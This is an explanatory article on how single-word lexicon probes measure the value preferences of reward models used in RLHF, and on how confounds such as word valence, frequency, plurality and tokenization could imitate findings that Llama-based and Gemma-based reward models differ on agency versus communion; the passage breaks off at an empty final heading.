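# Confounds in lexicon-based probing of reward model value preferences

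## How single words are used to read a reward model's values

A reward model is a neural network used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human judgments influence the finished chatbot through these scores, researchers want to know which values the scores favour.

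A lexicon probe is a recent way to read a reward model's values from single words. A researcher has the model score individual words, each as the whole answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists have long kept lexicons, which are lists of words that experts have assigned to categories such as achievement or friendship. The researcher averages the scores over each category and compares the averages. If words about relationships outscore words about individual success, the model may favour relationships, or the relationship words may be more cheerful, more common or shorter, and the scores may follow one of those properties instead.

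### From base model to reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, which is a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into one number for each piece of text that could come next. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post that analyzes a reward model with about seven billion parameters, explains that the developer replaces this last layer, which had some 50,000 outputs, with a layer that has a single output. The other layers stay, along with what they learned in pretraining.

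The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer a has score $r_a$ and answer b has score $r_b$, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

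When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the answer people chose. This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points. When it trails by three points, the loss is about 3.05, and the training step changes the network much more.

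The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant c to both changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss, because $(r_a + c) - (r_b + c) = r_a - r_b$. The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states in a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Training therefore does not determine where zero lies. A score of −7 for "freedom" does not mean that the model rates freedom badly, and a score of 4 from one model is not meaningfully higher than a score of 2 from another.

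Part of this looseness comes from how people collect the data. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, though *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason for this restriction. Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to each other, but one constant for the whole model would still be undetermined. Some developers set it afterwards by shifting the scores to average zero.

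### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Language models process text as tokens rather than as letters or words. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words, word fragments, punctuation or bits of computer code. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 100,000 came from an existing vocabulary and 28,000 were added for languages other than English, and that a token covers just under four characters of English text on average. Gemma's vocabulary is twice as large, at about 256,000 tokens.

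A reward model's vocabulary is small enough to test completely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models that ranked well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model every token in its vocabulary as the entire response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by score. They call this exhaustive token search. It quickly becomes impractical for longer responses, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token sequences.

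The older alternative is to skip the reward model and read a language model's log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. One run of the network yields all of them, whereas a reward model needs a separate run for every token. But a log-probability measures how likely a continuation is, not how good it is. When Christian and colleagues tried the method on Gemma models, "The" and "A" ranked near the top of many lists, and some of the pretrained models ranked "Pizza" and "Chocolate" high. The researchers add that a differently worded prompt might have given lists closer to those of the reward models.

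This line of work began with a finding about two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. In the Gemma model's ranking, variants of "love" fill most of the top places, and "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (an obscure coinage for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own) also appear there. In the Llama model's ranking, "freedom" comes first, and "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" also rank high. Christian and colleagues describe the Llama list as a more individualistic and active picture of human value.

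The Llama model scores "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of 53 to 47 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Lower-case "love" scores 2.28 in the same model, so changing the capitals moves the score about nine times as far as changing "freedom" to "LOVE". Some form of "love" is the top token in eight of the ten models, including four of the six with a Llama base, and one of those four comes from the same developer as this model. "LIFE" is the top token in another, which leaves this model as the only one where "freedom" leads. The top token alone therefore does not show how Llama and Gemma reward models differ, which is a good reason to average over many words.

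The lowest-scoring words form a less clear pattern than the highest-scoring ones. The Gemma model gives its lowest scores to words for violence, slurs and some names of minority groups. The Llama model gives its lowest scores mostly to fragments of program code, but also to names of minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data. If so, a low score for a name reflects the answers it appeared in, and is little evidence of any view of the people it names.

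The ten models also score tokens on very different scales. The mean token score is −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another, as one would expect if the zero point is arbitrary. The variance ranges from under 0.001 to about 12. All ten distributions are positively skewed, with most tokens clustered at low scores and a few scoring much higher. The researchers think this shape may suit RLHF, which pushes a language model towards the highest rewards, where fine distinctions matter most.

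Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Its data came to 1.8 million choices over about 7,500 items. The models' rankings agreed much more with one another than with the human ranking, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 compared with 0.29, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The two tasks differed somewhat, because many of the items are several words long and the volunteers saw pictures.

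### From word scores to a category score

Someone reading a ranking of 128,000 tokens can pick out the words that make a good story. A lexicon prevents this because experts sorted its words beforehand and for other purposes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) combined token rankings with lexicons in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Their main lexicon covers the "Big Two" of social psychology: agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). They found that Llama reward models rank agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma reward models do.

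This small example shows the arithmetic with three communion words, three agency words, and invented scores from two reward models. Ranks count up from the lowest score, so 6 is best.

| Word | Category | Score, model A | Rank, model A | Score, model B | Rank, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | communion | 4.0 | 6 | −6.5 | 5 |
| family | communion | 2.5 | 5 | −8.0 | 3 |
| friends | communion | 1.5 | 3 | −9.0 | 1 |
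| freedom | agency | 2.0 | 4 | −6.0 | 6 |
| success | agency | 1.0 | 2 | −7.0 | 4 |
| skill | agency | −0.5 | 1 | −8.5 | 2 |

The researcher scores each word as a complete response, ranks the scores within each model, and averages the ranks by category. In model A, the average rank is 4.7 for communion words and 2.3 for agency words, so the category contrast, communion minus agency, is +2.3 after rounding. In model B, the averages are 3 and 4, for a contrast of −1. Model A leans towards communion and model B towards agency, even though all of model B's scores are far below all of model A's.

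The free constant cancels when the researcher subtracts one category's average score from the other's within a single model and prompt, so it alone would not require ranks. But the subtraction does not remove differences in how widely each model's scores are spread. A half-point difference between the categories would be enormous in the model whose variance is below 0.001 and slight in the one whose variance is 12. Converting the scores to ranks puts all the models on one scale.

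Ranks discard the distances between scores. In a ranking of the whole vocabulary, the step from first to second place counts the same as any step in the crowded middle. A rough estimate from the variance of the "freedom" model suggests that a change of 0.1 points in the middle could move a token past thousands of others, while a gap of similar size at the top separates neighbours. A rank contrast can therefore look large when the underlying scores hardly differ.

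The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues summarized each category by its median rank, which a single extreme word cannot change much. It also repeated the measurement with 54 wordings of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and they varied in adjective ("greatest", "best", "most good"), scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and how they requested a one-word reply. Varying the prompt guards against results that depend on one wording, but it does not control for properties of the category words other than their meaning, because the same words are used throughout.

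### What a confound is

In a lexicon probe, a confound is any property other than the value of interest that differs between the word categories and also affects the score. A property that does only one of these can be ignored. For example, loaf size is a confound when someone compares the average price of a loaf at two bakeries to find out which is more expensive. If one bakery bakes bigger loaves, its average will be higher even if both charge the same per gram. If it charges less per gram, the averages may come out equal and hide the difference.

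Reward models are known to respond to properties of this sort. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, adding the phrase "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France clearly raised its score, while web addresses lowered the score. The model learned to penalize web addresses from the human comparisons it was trained on, in which a commenter on the post counted 940 pairs with an address only in the rejected answer and 199 with one only in the chosen answer.

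*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula does not keep people's habits out of a reward model. A systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers is consistent with the formula, and it can reverse the ranking people would reach on reflection. A reward model can therefore predict its training comparisons accurately even when its scores partly reflect habit.

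Single-word scores have six main possible confounds, including valence, frequency, tokenization and response length. Valence, the pleasantness of a word's meaning, is the obvious one, because almost any pleasant word is a passable answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues found higher scores for positive words and for common words. Tokenization is a possible confound because tokens don't match words one to one. "love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens, as are the same letters with and without a space in front, and an exhaustive search of single tokens misses any word that needs two. Adding those words back makes the responses differ in length, which is known to influence how reward models score ordinary answers.

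The absence of context can act as a property of a word because words differ in how much their meaning depends on the sentence around them. Christian and colleagues point to words about sex and identity, which may be entirely appropriate in an educational answer and offensive elsewhere. A score for the word alone has to cover both uses.

The result also depends on the choice of words. In the toy example, deleting "love" cuts model A's contrast in raw scores from 1.8 to 1.2. Real lexicons are longer, but someone still has to decide which words to include. The Big Two dictionary lists many entries as stems, such as "achiev\*", and Christian and colleagues completed them by hand into 963 words, of which 162 are nouns. They had considered completing the stems automatically, but "win\*" would then have added "winter" and "wing" to the agency list.

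## The agency and communion result, and how a confound could imitate it

For their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues reused the ten reward models from the earlier vocabulary search. They scored the 162 Big Two nouns with each model under all 54 wordings of the question, which gives 540 pairs of median ranks for agency and communion. They used only nouns, mainly to save computation.

The Llama models lean towards agency and the Gemma models towards communion when the question asks for the best thing, and the pattern reverses when it asks for the worst thing. This is a three-way interaction of category, base model and framing, because the effect of category on the gap between the families changes with the framing.

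The gaps are modest. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the observations, ranges from 0.40 to 0.43. If the medians in each family followed bell curves of equal width, a random median from the higher family would exceed a random one from the lower family about 61% of the time.

The Llama models prefer agency only by comparison with the Gemma models. In both families, a model's ten highest-ranked words include more communion words than agency words on average. The averages are five communion words and no agency words for Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama models.

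The researchers also reexamined the data from the vocabulary search, which cover verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. The search had only two usable questions, "greatest thing ever" and "worst thing ever", too few for a statistical test. The trends were the same, so the result does not seem to depend on the choice of nouns.

### A second word list gives a different pattern

Christian and colleagues repeated the measurement with the second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD2), which sorts words under five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The dictionary lists virtues and vices for each concern, but the researchers used only the virtues to keep the work manageable.

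The families differ here too. In the vocabulary search data, for instance, Llama models lean towards authority and Gemma models towards sanctity. But the family that ranks authority words higher as answers to "What is the best thing?" also ranks them higher as answers to "What is the worst thing?", and the same is true for loyalty and sanctity words.

That result is odd for a measurement of values. If one model has a stronger preference for authority than another, it should score "obedience" higher than the other model does as an answer to the first question, and lower as an answer to the second. This reversal appears for the Big Two words but not for these three categories.

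### Two base models, one training recipe

The developers of the ten published models used different preference data and methods, and those choices might happen to line up with the base model, which could explain the whole result. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from two instruction-tuned base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons for two passes, with the same loss, learning rate and batch size. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ranked its vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" question.

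With the Skywork collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the expected gap was widest at the first save and narrowed over the first four. The ranks of both categories settled after roughly a third of training, and the gap remained at the final step, 9,578.

The team then trained reward models on samples of about 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, Unified Feedback. Switching collections made little difference, but adding comparisons helped. It took about 100,000 to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma.

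Two cases complicate that figure. A reward model built on Alibaba's three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma model did. Its distance from the Llama model did not shrink during the Skywork training, and it persisted at the largest sample of the second collection. In the second case, two published models from the developer of the "love" and "freedom" models described earlier show a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The researchers suggest that this developer's method, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, may also preserve its leanings.

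In these runs, both models were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings, so neither the preference data nor the training method can explain the gap between them. The gap therefore comes from the base models, and the researchers found the same difference in the base models' log-probabilities. But the cause could be the network's size, its token vocabulary, or anything it learned in pretraining.

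A reward model can inherit a tendency to score common or cheerful words higher in the same way it could inherit a value, so the runs do not show that what it inherits is a value. In 2025, Christian and colleagues suspected this kind of leakage from pretraining when they found that common words scored higher. The narrowing does not show it either, because two models that learn from the same comparisons should become more alike in how strongly they reward cheerful words as well as in any values the comparisons express.

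The words that moved most during training show how a confound could imitate the result. As examples from the Gemma model, Christian and colleagues name "choice", which rose, and "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers", which fell. In the Llama model, "compromises", "marriages" and "families" rose while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. These movements fit a shift toward agency in the Gemma model and toward communion in the Llama model. However, all six communion words in these examples are plural and all three agency words are singular, so the same nine words would have moved in the same directions if training had only made the Gemma model score plurals lower and the Llama model score them higher. Plurals may not explain the result, but these examples can't rule out that explanation.

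### The bias formula

Suppose that the score of word w in model m has three parts:

$$s_m(w) = a_m + v_m(w) + b_m\,x(w)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's arbitrary constant, and $v_m(w)$ is the part of the score that reflects the value of interest. The covariate $x(w)$ is another property of the word, such as its valence, and the slope $b_m$ is the number of points that one unit of $x(w)$ adds to the score in model $m$.

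Now average over the communion words, average over the agency words, and subtract. The constant drops out. Write $V_m$ for the true category contrast, meaning the communion average of $v_m$ minus its agency average. The measured contrast is then

$$C_m = V_m + b_m(\bar{x}_{com} - \bar{x}_{ag})$$

The claim about base models compares two such contrasts, one from a Gemma model (G) and one from a Llama model (L):

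$$C_G - C_L = (V_G - V_L) + (b_G - b_L)(\bar{x}_{com} - \bar{x}_{ag})$$

The last term is the bias. It is the difference between the two models' valence slopes multiplied by the difference between the two lists' average valence, so valence biases the comparison only when both differences are nonzero.

In a made-up example, the communion words average one unit higher in valence (pleasantness) than the agency words, and neither model's rankings depend on communion or agency as such. One unit of valence raises a word by 10 percentile ranks in the Gemma model and by 6 in the Llama model, so the measured contrasts are +10 and +6. Both models seem to favour communion, and Gemma seems to favour it more. This matches the pattern of the top-ten counts, but here it is due entirely to valence. If one unit of valence raised words by 10 ranks in both models, both would still seem to favour communion,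 but equally. The bias can also hide a real difference between the models. If the Llama model truly favoured communion by 4 ranks more than the Gemma model, the two contrasts in the first case would be equal.

The comparison between families is therefore more robust to confounds than a claim about a single model. Any covariate on which the word lists differ could confound the claim that Gemma models favour communion, but the claim that they favour it more than Llama models do is vulnerable only to those covariates that also affect the two families' scores differently.

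Using raw scores would by itself produce unequal slopes. In the figures Christian and colleagues reported in 2025, the standard deviation of token scores is about eight times as large in one Gemma model as in another of the same size, so the two models' raw-score slopes would differ by that factor even if they responded equally strongly to valence. Using ranks removes most of this difference.

The formula is exact when lists are compared by their averages and effects are linear. It is approximate for the 2026 study, which used medians. Linearity is also an approximation, because Christian and colleagues found a steeper relation between sentiment and score among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. Two lists with equal average valence can therefore differ in average score if one mixes very pleasant words with unpleasant ones. With several covariates, each contributes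 its own product, and the products may add up or offset one another.

### An old error in social psychology

The same term arises in social psychology. Yzerbyt, Muller and Judd (2004), in *Adjusting researchers' approach to adjustment*, derived an equivalent expression for experiments that cross a measured trait with a manipulated condition. Their leading example is an experiment on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when a poor result might confirm a stereotype about their group. Participants from different ethnic groups took a test that the experimenters described either as a measure of ability or as something else. The groups differed in earlier test results, so the analysis included those results as a covariate.

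Yzerbyt and colleagues proved that adding the covariate in this way removes none of the bias. It adjusts only for the fact that people with lower earlier results do worse overall. The rival explanation is that the description of the test affects these people more, whatever their group, and ruling that out requires a separate slope for each description. In a lexicon probe, word category corresponds to ethnic group, the base model to the test description, and valence to earlier results. "Controlling for valence" with one slope for all the models therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the effect of valence differs between base models.

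They simulated data with no true interaction, a correlation of 0.8 between trait and covariate, and a moderate difference in slopes. The usual analysis reported a significant interaction in 51% of runs, where 5% would be correct. A test for the difference in slopes detected it in only 35% of runs, so a researcher who drops the extra term because that test is not significant may well be keeping the bias. They also searched the 2002 volumes of four journals and found 21 articles in which the problem arose, none of which had included the term.

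More data do not help either. Shi and Nehorai (2017), in *Robustness of meta-analyses in finding gene × environment interactions*, give the same formula for genetics, where the question is whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. They simulated up to 50 studies of 1,000 people each, with a gene that had no effect and an omitted covariate interaction that explained 0.1% of the variation in the trait. When they pooled the studies with a standard method, the false positive rate rose with the number of studies. Including the interaction brought the rate back to normal.

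The same objection applies to the 54 questions. The lists are imbalanced in the same way for every question, so averaging over the questions only makes a biased estimate more precise. It does help that half of the questions ask for the opposite of what the other half ask for.

### Asking for the worst thing

A model that values communion should rank "friendship" high among the best things and low among the worst. If the Gemma models value communion more than the Llama models do, the difference between the two families' rankings of such words should change sign when the question switches from best to worst. A confound must produce the same change of sign to imitate a preference for communion.

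Many covariates seem unable to imitate the agency and communion result. If a reward model gives words a bonus simply because they are common, it should do so under either question. The same goes for short words and words that fit into one token. As long as the bonus is larger in one family by the same amount under both framings, it pushes the comparison in the same direction both times.

The effect of valence, by contrast, depends on the question. In 2025 Christian and colleagues measured how scores vary with a word's sentiment, using a lexicon that rates words from −5 to 5. Pleasant words scored higher when the question asked for the best or greatest thing, and unpleasant words scored higher when it asked for the worst. This pattern was largely the same across the ten models. When the slope of score against sentiment changes from positive to negative in both families, the difference between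 the families can change sign too.

The table gives an example of this, using invented numbers in percentile ranks. Each entry in the two middle columns is the Gemma contrast minus the Llama contrast.

| What differs between the families | "Best" questions | "Worst" questions | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value, by 4 ranks | +4 | −4 | 4 |
| The response to valence | +4 | −4 | 4 |
| The response to word frequency | +4 | +4 | 0 |
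| A value by 4 and the response to frequency by 2 | +6 | −2 | 4 |

The last column shows the "best" result minus the "worst" result, divided by two. A steady frequency bonus cancels out, even in the mixed case in the bottom row, but valence remains at full strength. The three-way interaction in the 2026 study tests whether the same difference is zero, so it already removes any confound that acts equally under both framings but doesn't protect against valence.

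The argument about frequency has a loophole, because only the difference $b_G - b_L$ has to change sign, and it can do so while both slopes stay positive. Suppose that one unit of frequency raises a word by 7 ranks in the Gemma model and 3 in the Llama model under "best", and by 3 and 7 under "worst". Common words gain ranks in all four cases, but the comparison between the families still reverses.

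This would take something of a coincidence, but the size of the frequency effect does change with the question. Christian and colleagues found a significant positive slope in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". When they held sentiment constant, the counts became two, five and eight, so the effect was clearest under the negative question. They did not compare the slopes of the Gemma and Llama models, which is the comparison needed to rule this explanation out. Without it, the reversal makes frequency unlikely to be the sole cause of the Big Two result but does not exclude it.

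Valence can imitate the reversal but does not have to. Its slope changes sign between the "best" and "worst" framings in both families, but the difference between the two families' slopes may keep the same sign. This would happen if the Gemma models responded more strongly to pleasantness under "best" and the Llama models responded more strongly to unpleasantness under "worst".

### What the test leaves standing

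For the Big Two words, the reversal therefore leaves two leading explanations, an inherited value and an inherited difference in the response to valence. The second works only if one list is more pleasant than the other and the family that seems to favour the more pleasant list responds more strongly to pleasantness.

The pair of models from one developer shows some sign of the second condition. Slurs and violent words are at the bottom of the Gemma ranking, while the bottom of the Llama ranking is mostly program code, which suggests that unpleasantness counts for more in the Gemma model. One pair is weak evidence about two model families, but the worry is familiar from research on people. *The role of valence in the perception of agency and communion* (Suitner and Maass, 2008) starts from the observation that the evaluative side of social judgments may mask the other dimensions a researcher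 wants to study.

For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the test gives the opposite result, since the difference keeps its direction when the question is reversed. Neither approval nor a simple valence effect predicts this. A consistent response to word frequency or word form does, and so does prominence, because a model for which authority is a salient topic might rank its words high as answers to any large question, positive or negative. Under either explanation, these ranks do not justify saying that Llama models "value" authority.

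This also matters for the Big Two result, because the same ten models produced both results. If something other than approval moves the authority words in the same direction under both framings, it probably moves the agency and communion words to some extent too. The reversal then shows only that a value, or valence, has a larger effect on those words than this other factor does.

"Love", the most quoted word, behaves in this mixed way. In 2025 Christian and colleagues also ranked the tokens by the sum of their "best" and "worst" scores and by the difference between the two. In the three Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, forms of "love" rank near the top by sum, next to noncommittal answers such as "subjective" and "Impossible". The lists sorted by difference begin with "joy" and "bliss", and "love" is not among the first twenty in any of the three, though it is in all six Llama models.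 One word hardly moves the median of a whole category, so this does not overturn the category result. But "love" at the top of a Gemma ranking is weaker evidence of a communal outlook than it appears, because in the largest Gemma models part of its lead remains when the prompt is about the worst thing in existence.

The training runs cannot distinguish a value preference from a response to valence, because the researchers tracked them only with a positive question, "greatest thing ever". A value preference, a response to valence and a bonus for common words would all produce a gap of the same sign on that question. Testing the saved checkpoints again with a "worst" question would show whether the part of the gap that fades during training is the part that reverses when the question is negative.

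## What the word lists were built to measure

Christian and colleagues report that Gemma reward models lean towards "communion", a label from a word list that psychologists compiled to measure what people write about. Their validation studies give good reason to trust the label when someone counts the listed words in a job advertisement, but weaker reason when a network scores the same words one at a time.

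### Counting words in a text

The Big Two dictionary follows the method of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC, pronounced "Luke"), a program that social psychologists have used since the 1990s. LIWC compares every word of a text with lists of words and word stems, and reports what share of the text falls in each category:

$$\text{category score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words in the text that are on the list}}{\text{all words in the text}}$$

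LIWC's documentation page *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech. If 50 of the words are on the positive emotion list and 10 are on the affiliation list, the speech scores 5.0% for positive emotion and 1.0% for affiliation. The current version has over 100 lists, and they overlap. "Celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement, so those two scores are not independent even in LIWC's original use.

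Counting words from a list measures how much a text discusses a topic, not whether the text approves of it. An essay that condemns ambition and success will have a high achievement score. LIWC's list for power includes both "rich" and "poor", according to *The Big Two*, a set of unsigned lecture slides about the Big Two dictionary.

LIWC relies on a writer's choice of words, such as "friendship" rather than "success". In a lexicon probe, no writer makes that choice, and the evidence is the reward model's score for how good each word is as an answer. This score is arguably closer to a value than a word count is, but it is a different quantity and needs its own validation.

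### What the validation studies tested

Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) report four studies in *The big two dictionaries*. In the first, they compiled the agency and communion lists. In the second, they compared the lists with LIWC's categories and found that each list matched related categories and had little or no correspondence with unrelated ones. In the third, they compared the lists with people's ratings. In the fourth, they found that advertisements for male-dominated jobs contained more agentic than communal words, while advertisements for female-dominated jobs showed the opposite.

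According to the slides, a committee of six to eight trained judges proposed and revised the words, ending with 192 agency entries and 184 communion entries. For the third study, the researchers took 42 professions that 116 American adults had rated for competence and warmth. They then measured how similarly news articles use each profession's name and the words in each dictionary, and found that this similarity was fairly strongly related to the ratings. The fourth study drew on 20,000 advertisements from an American job board.

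The judges' sorting applies to reward models, because "friendship" is about relationships whether a person writes it or a model scores it. Using the judges' list also keeps researchers from sorting the words to suit their results. The job advertisements show that the lists detect a real difference between texts. But a probe depends on a link between rating agency words more highly and valuing agency more, and none of the four studies tested whether that link exists in people.

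The low correspondence with unrelated categories does not rule out confounds either, because two lists with no words in common can still differ in how pleasant or how common their words are. Before the dictionary existed, Abele, Uchronski and colleagues (2008) observed in *Towards an operationalization of the fundamental dimensions of agency and communion* that studies of the two dimensions did not always control for valence and word frequency.

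The moral dictionary has a similar history. Moral psychologists compiled the original version by hand to compare the moral language of conservative and liberal public figures, for instance in sermons. Jeremy Frimer extended and validated it as MFD2 in a 2020 replication of that work. This validation also used texts produced by people.

Christian and colleagues ran one test on a model for which they knew the right answer. They chose ten words from the MFD2 list of authority virtues, including "respect", "obedience" and "hierarchy", and trained a small Gemma model to give them as answers to questions about the greatest thing. The training made 50 passes over 360 question-and-answer pairs. To compare the retrained model with the original, they scored each token by multiplying the difference between the two models' log-probabilities by the average of their probabilities, so that words neither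 model is likely to produce count for little.

When the researchers used the same prompt format as in training, the ten words took the top ten places, and the authority virtues were the only MFD2 list with a score different from zero. But the training had promoted these words directly, so the result shows only that the score can detect promoted words. To test whether it can detect a value, researchers could train a model on long answers that defer to authority without using any of the listed words, then check whether those words rise in the ranking.

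Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, discuss a tension between the reliability of automated text analysis and its validity. A program counts the same text the same way every time, whether or not the count measures what its label suggests. A reward model's score for a word is just as repeatable, so repeatability is not enough to show that either measure is valid.

### Where word counts went wrong

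LIWC's developers concede that the program is crude. It counts "mad" as an anger word, for example, even in "he's mad for her". In the documentation, they argue that this seldom matters because a happy writer tends to use few other angry words and several positive ones, which outweigh the miscounted word. This argument depends on the text having many words. The developers advise some scepticism about any text with fewer than 25 to 50 words, and consider a text of 10,000 words far more reliable than one of 100.

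The defence also requires the errors to be unrelated to one another, and they were not in a study of messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001. Back, Küfner and Egloff ran the messages through LIWC and found that anger rose steadily throughout the day. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 of the messages for each anger word and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical messages to a single pager. Those messages reported that a computer needed rebooting and contained the word "critical", which LIWC counts as anger.

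The computer sent its first reboot message at 11:42 a.m. and was sending about 550 an hour by mid-afternoon. Total traffic declined from the afternoon onwards, so these messages made up a growing share of it. The correlation between time of day and anger words per message was 0.84 with the reboot messages and 0.20 without them. Without them, anger words still doubled after the first attack, from 0.019 to 0.039 per message, but did not keep rising. According to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, Back and colleagues accepted the correction for anger but reported that their findings for sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

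Pury found the error because she had opened the data in a spreadsheet, which shows the messages line by line, whereas LIWC had combined them. The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* reports that she was looking for signs of courage at the time.

A probe scores each word once, so a single word cannot dominate the result in this way. But a word can still be on the list for one sense and get its score for another. Christian and colleagues give "support" as an example of a communion word, and "support" is also what a software company's help desk provides. A reward model trained on answers to technical questions may have learned more about the second sense. There are no other words from a writer to outweigh this error, so only the rest of the list can, and only if its other words do not share the problem. Pury recommends reading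 samples of each key word in context. For a probe, the equivalent is to publish every word's score, so that readers can see which words produce the category's result.

A few very common words can also distort estimates made from word lists. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) found this when comparing ways to estimate the well-being of American regions from tweets. Methods that learned from data which language goes with well-being were more robust, and their estimates correlated with Gallup's survey results at up to 0.64.

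A word count weights each word by how often people use it, so a handful of words can dominate a category. The median rank of a category avoids this by weighting every listed word equally. Counts of the top ten tokens do not. If "Love", "love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens, one word can fill several of the ten places, and a model that scores that word highly will appear to favor communion as a whole.

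Jaidka and colleagues had a survey to compare the word lists with, so they could tell that the lists had failed. Studies of reward models have no such survey. The nearest substitute would be the model's choices between full answers that express different values, but the agency and communion study does not compare its word rankings with such choices.

Experiments on emotion words support LIWC more strongly. In *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007) had people write about sad and amusing memories, and in two further experiments recorded people's reactions to sad and amusing film clips. The emotion counts differed between conditions as expected, and the researchers concluded that LIWC validly measures verbal expression of emotion. In the third experiment, the counts were mostly only weakly related to participants' personality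 and their general tendency to react emotionally or show emotion.

So the counts tracked what people were expressing at that moment much better than what they were like in general. A probe could have the same weakness, because it measures how a reward model scores words under one kind of question, while a claim about the model's values is about its dispositions across many kinds. The 54 wordings in the 2026 study only partly address this, because every one is a request for a one-word superlative.

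Longer word lists are not necessarily better. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (2020) compared three versions of LIWC with human coders, who had marked the emotional words in posts by 63 women with breast cancer in an online support group. The dictionary grew from about 2,300 entries in the 2001 version to nearly 6,400 in the 2015 version. The newer versions found more of the emotion the coders had marked, but they also labelled more unemotional words as emotional. For example, the 2007 version added "confident" and "resolve" to the emotion words. Overall, the 2001 version agreed best with the coders.

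### From dictionary entries to scored words

The word list changed several times between its development by psychologists and its use with reward models, and nobody has repeated the validation for the changed versions. It began with 376 entries, many of them stems. A stem with a wildcard saves effort when a program searches ordinary text, where false matches are often rare. LIWC's 2007 religion list included "monk\*" and "seminar\*", which also match "monkeys" and "seminar". These matches do more harm in a student's blog than in a sermon.

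Completing the stems by hand was sensible, because in a probe a false match such as "compass" would have counted as much toward communion as "compassionate". But this produced 963 words, about two and a half times the number of dictionary entries, and gave more weight to stems with many plausible completions. If one stem yields "achieve", "achiever" and "achievement" while another entry is a single complete word, the first idea counts three times and the second once. Averaging the words within each stem before averaging the stems would prevent this.

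The next step cuts the expanded list to 162 nouns, a sixth of its size. The main text of the study gives 263 Big Two word rankings for each model and question, but according to the appendix, this analysis used the 162 nouns. The paper does not explain the other 101. They could be spelling variants of the same nouns, which would count some nouns more than once, or words that are not nouns. The code is public, so other researchers can check.

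The list shrinks again for the base models' log-probabilities, because only 82 of the nouns, in lower case, are single tokens in both the Llama and Gemma vocabularies. The base-model and reward-model results therefore rest on overlapping but different sets of words, which a reader might miss because "agency" appears in both.

Christian and colleagues scored only the virtues in MFD2, so their results cover words for obedience but not words for subversion. Scoring the vices too could have helped explain why the authority, loyalty and sanctity results did not reverse with the question. If a family ranks authority virtues higher only because authority is a prominent topic for it, it should also rank words for subversion higher. It should rank them lower if the ranking reflects approval of authority. Valence would complicate the comparison because vice words are unpleasant by design, but a researcher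 could check whether the gap between virtues and vices is larger for authority than for the other concerns.

### Verbs, nouns and agency

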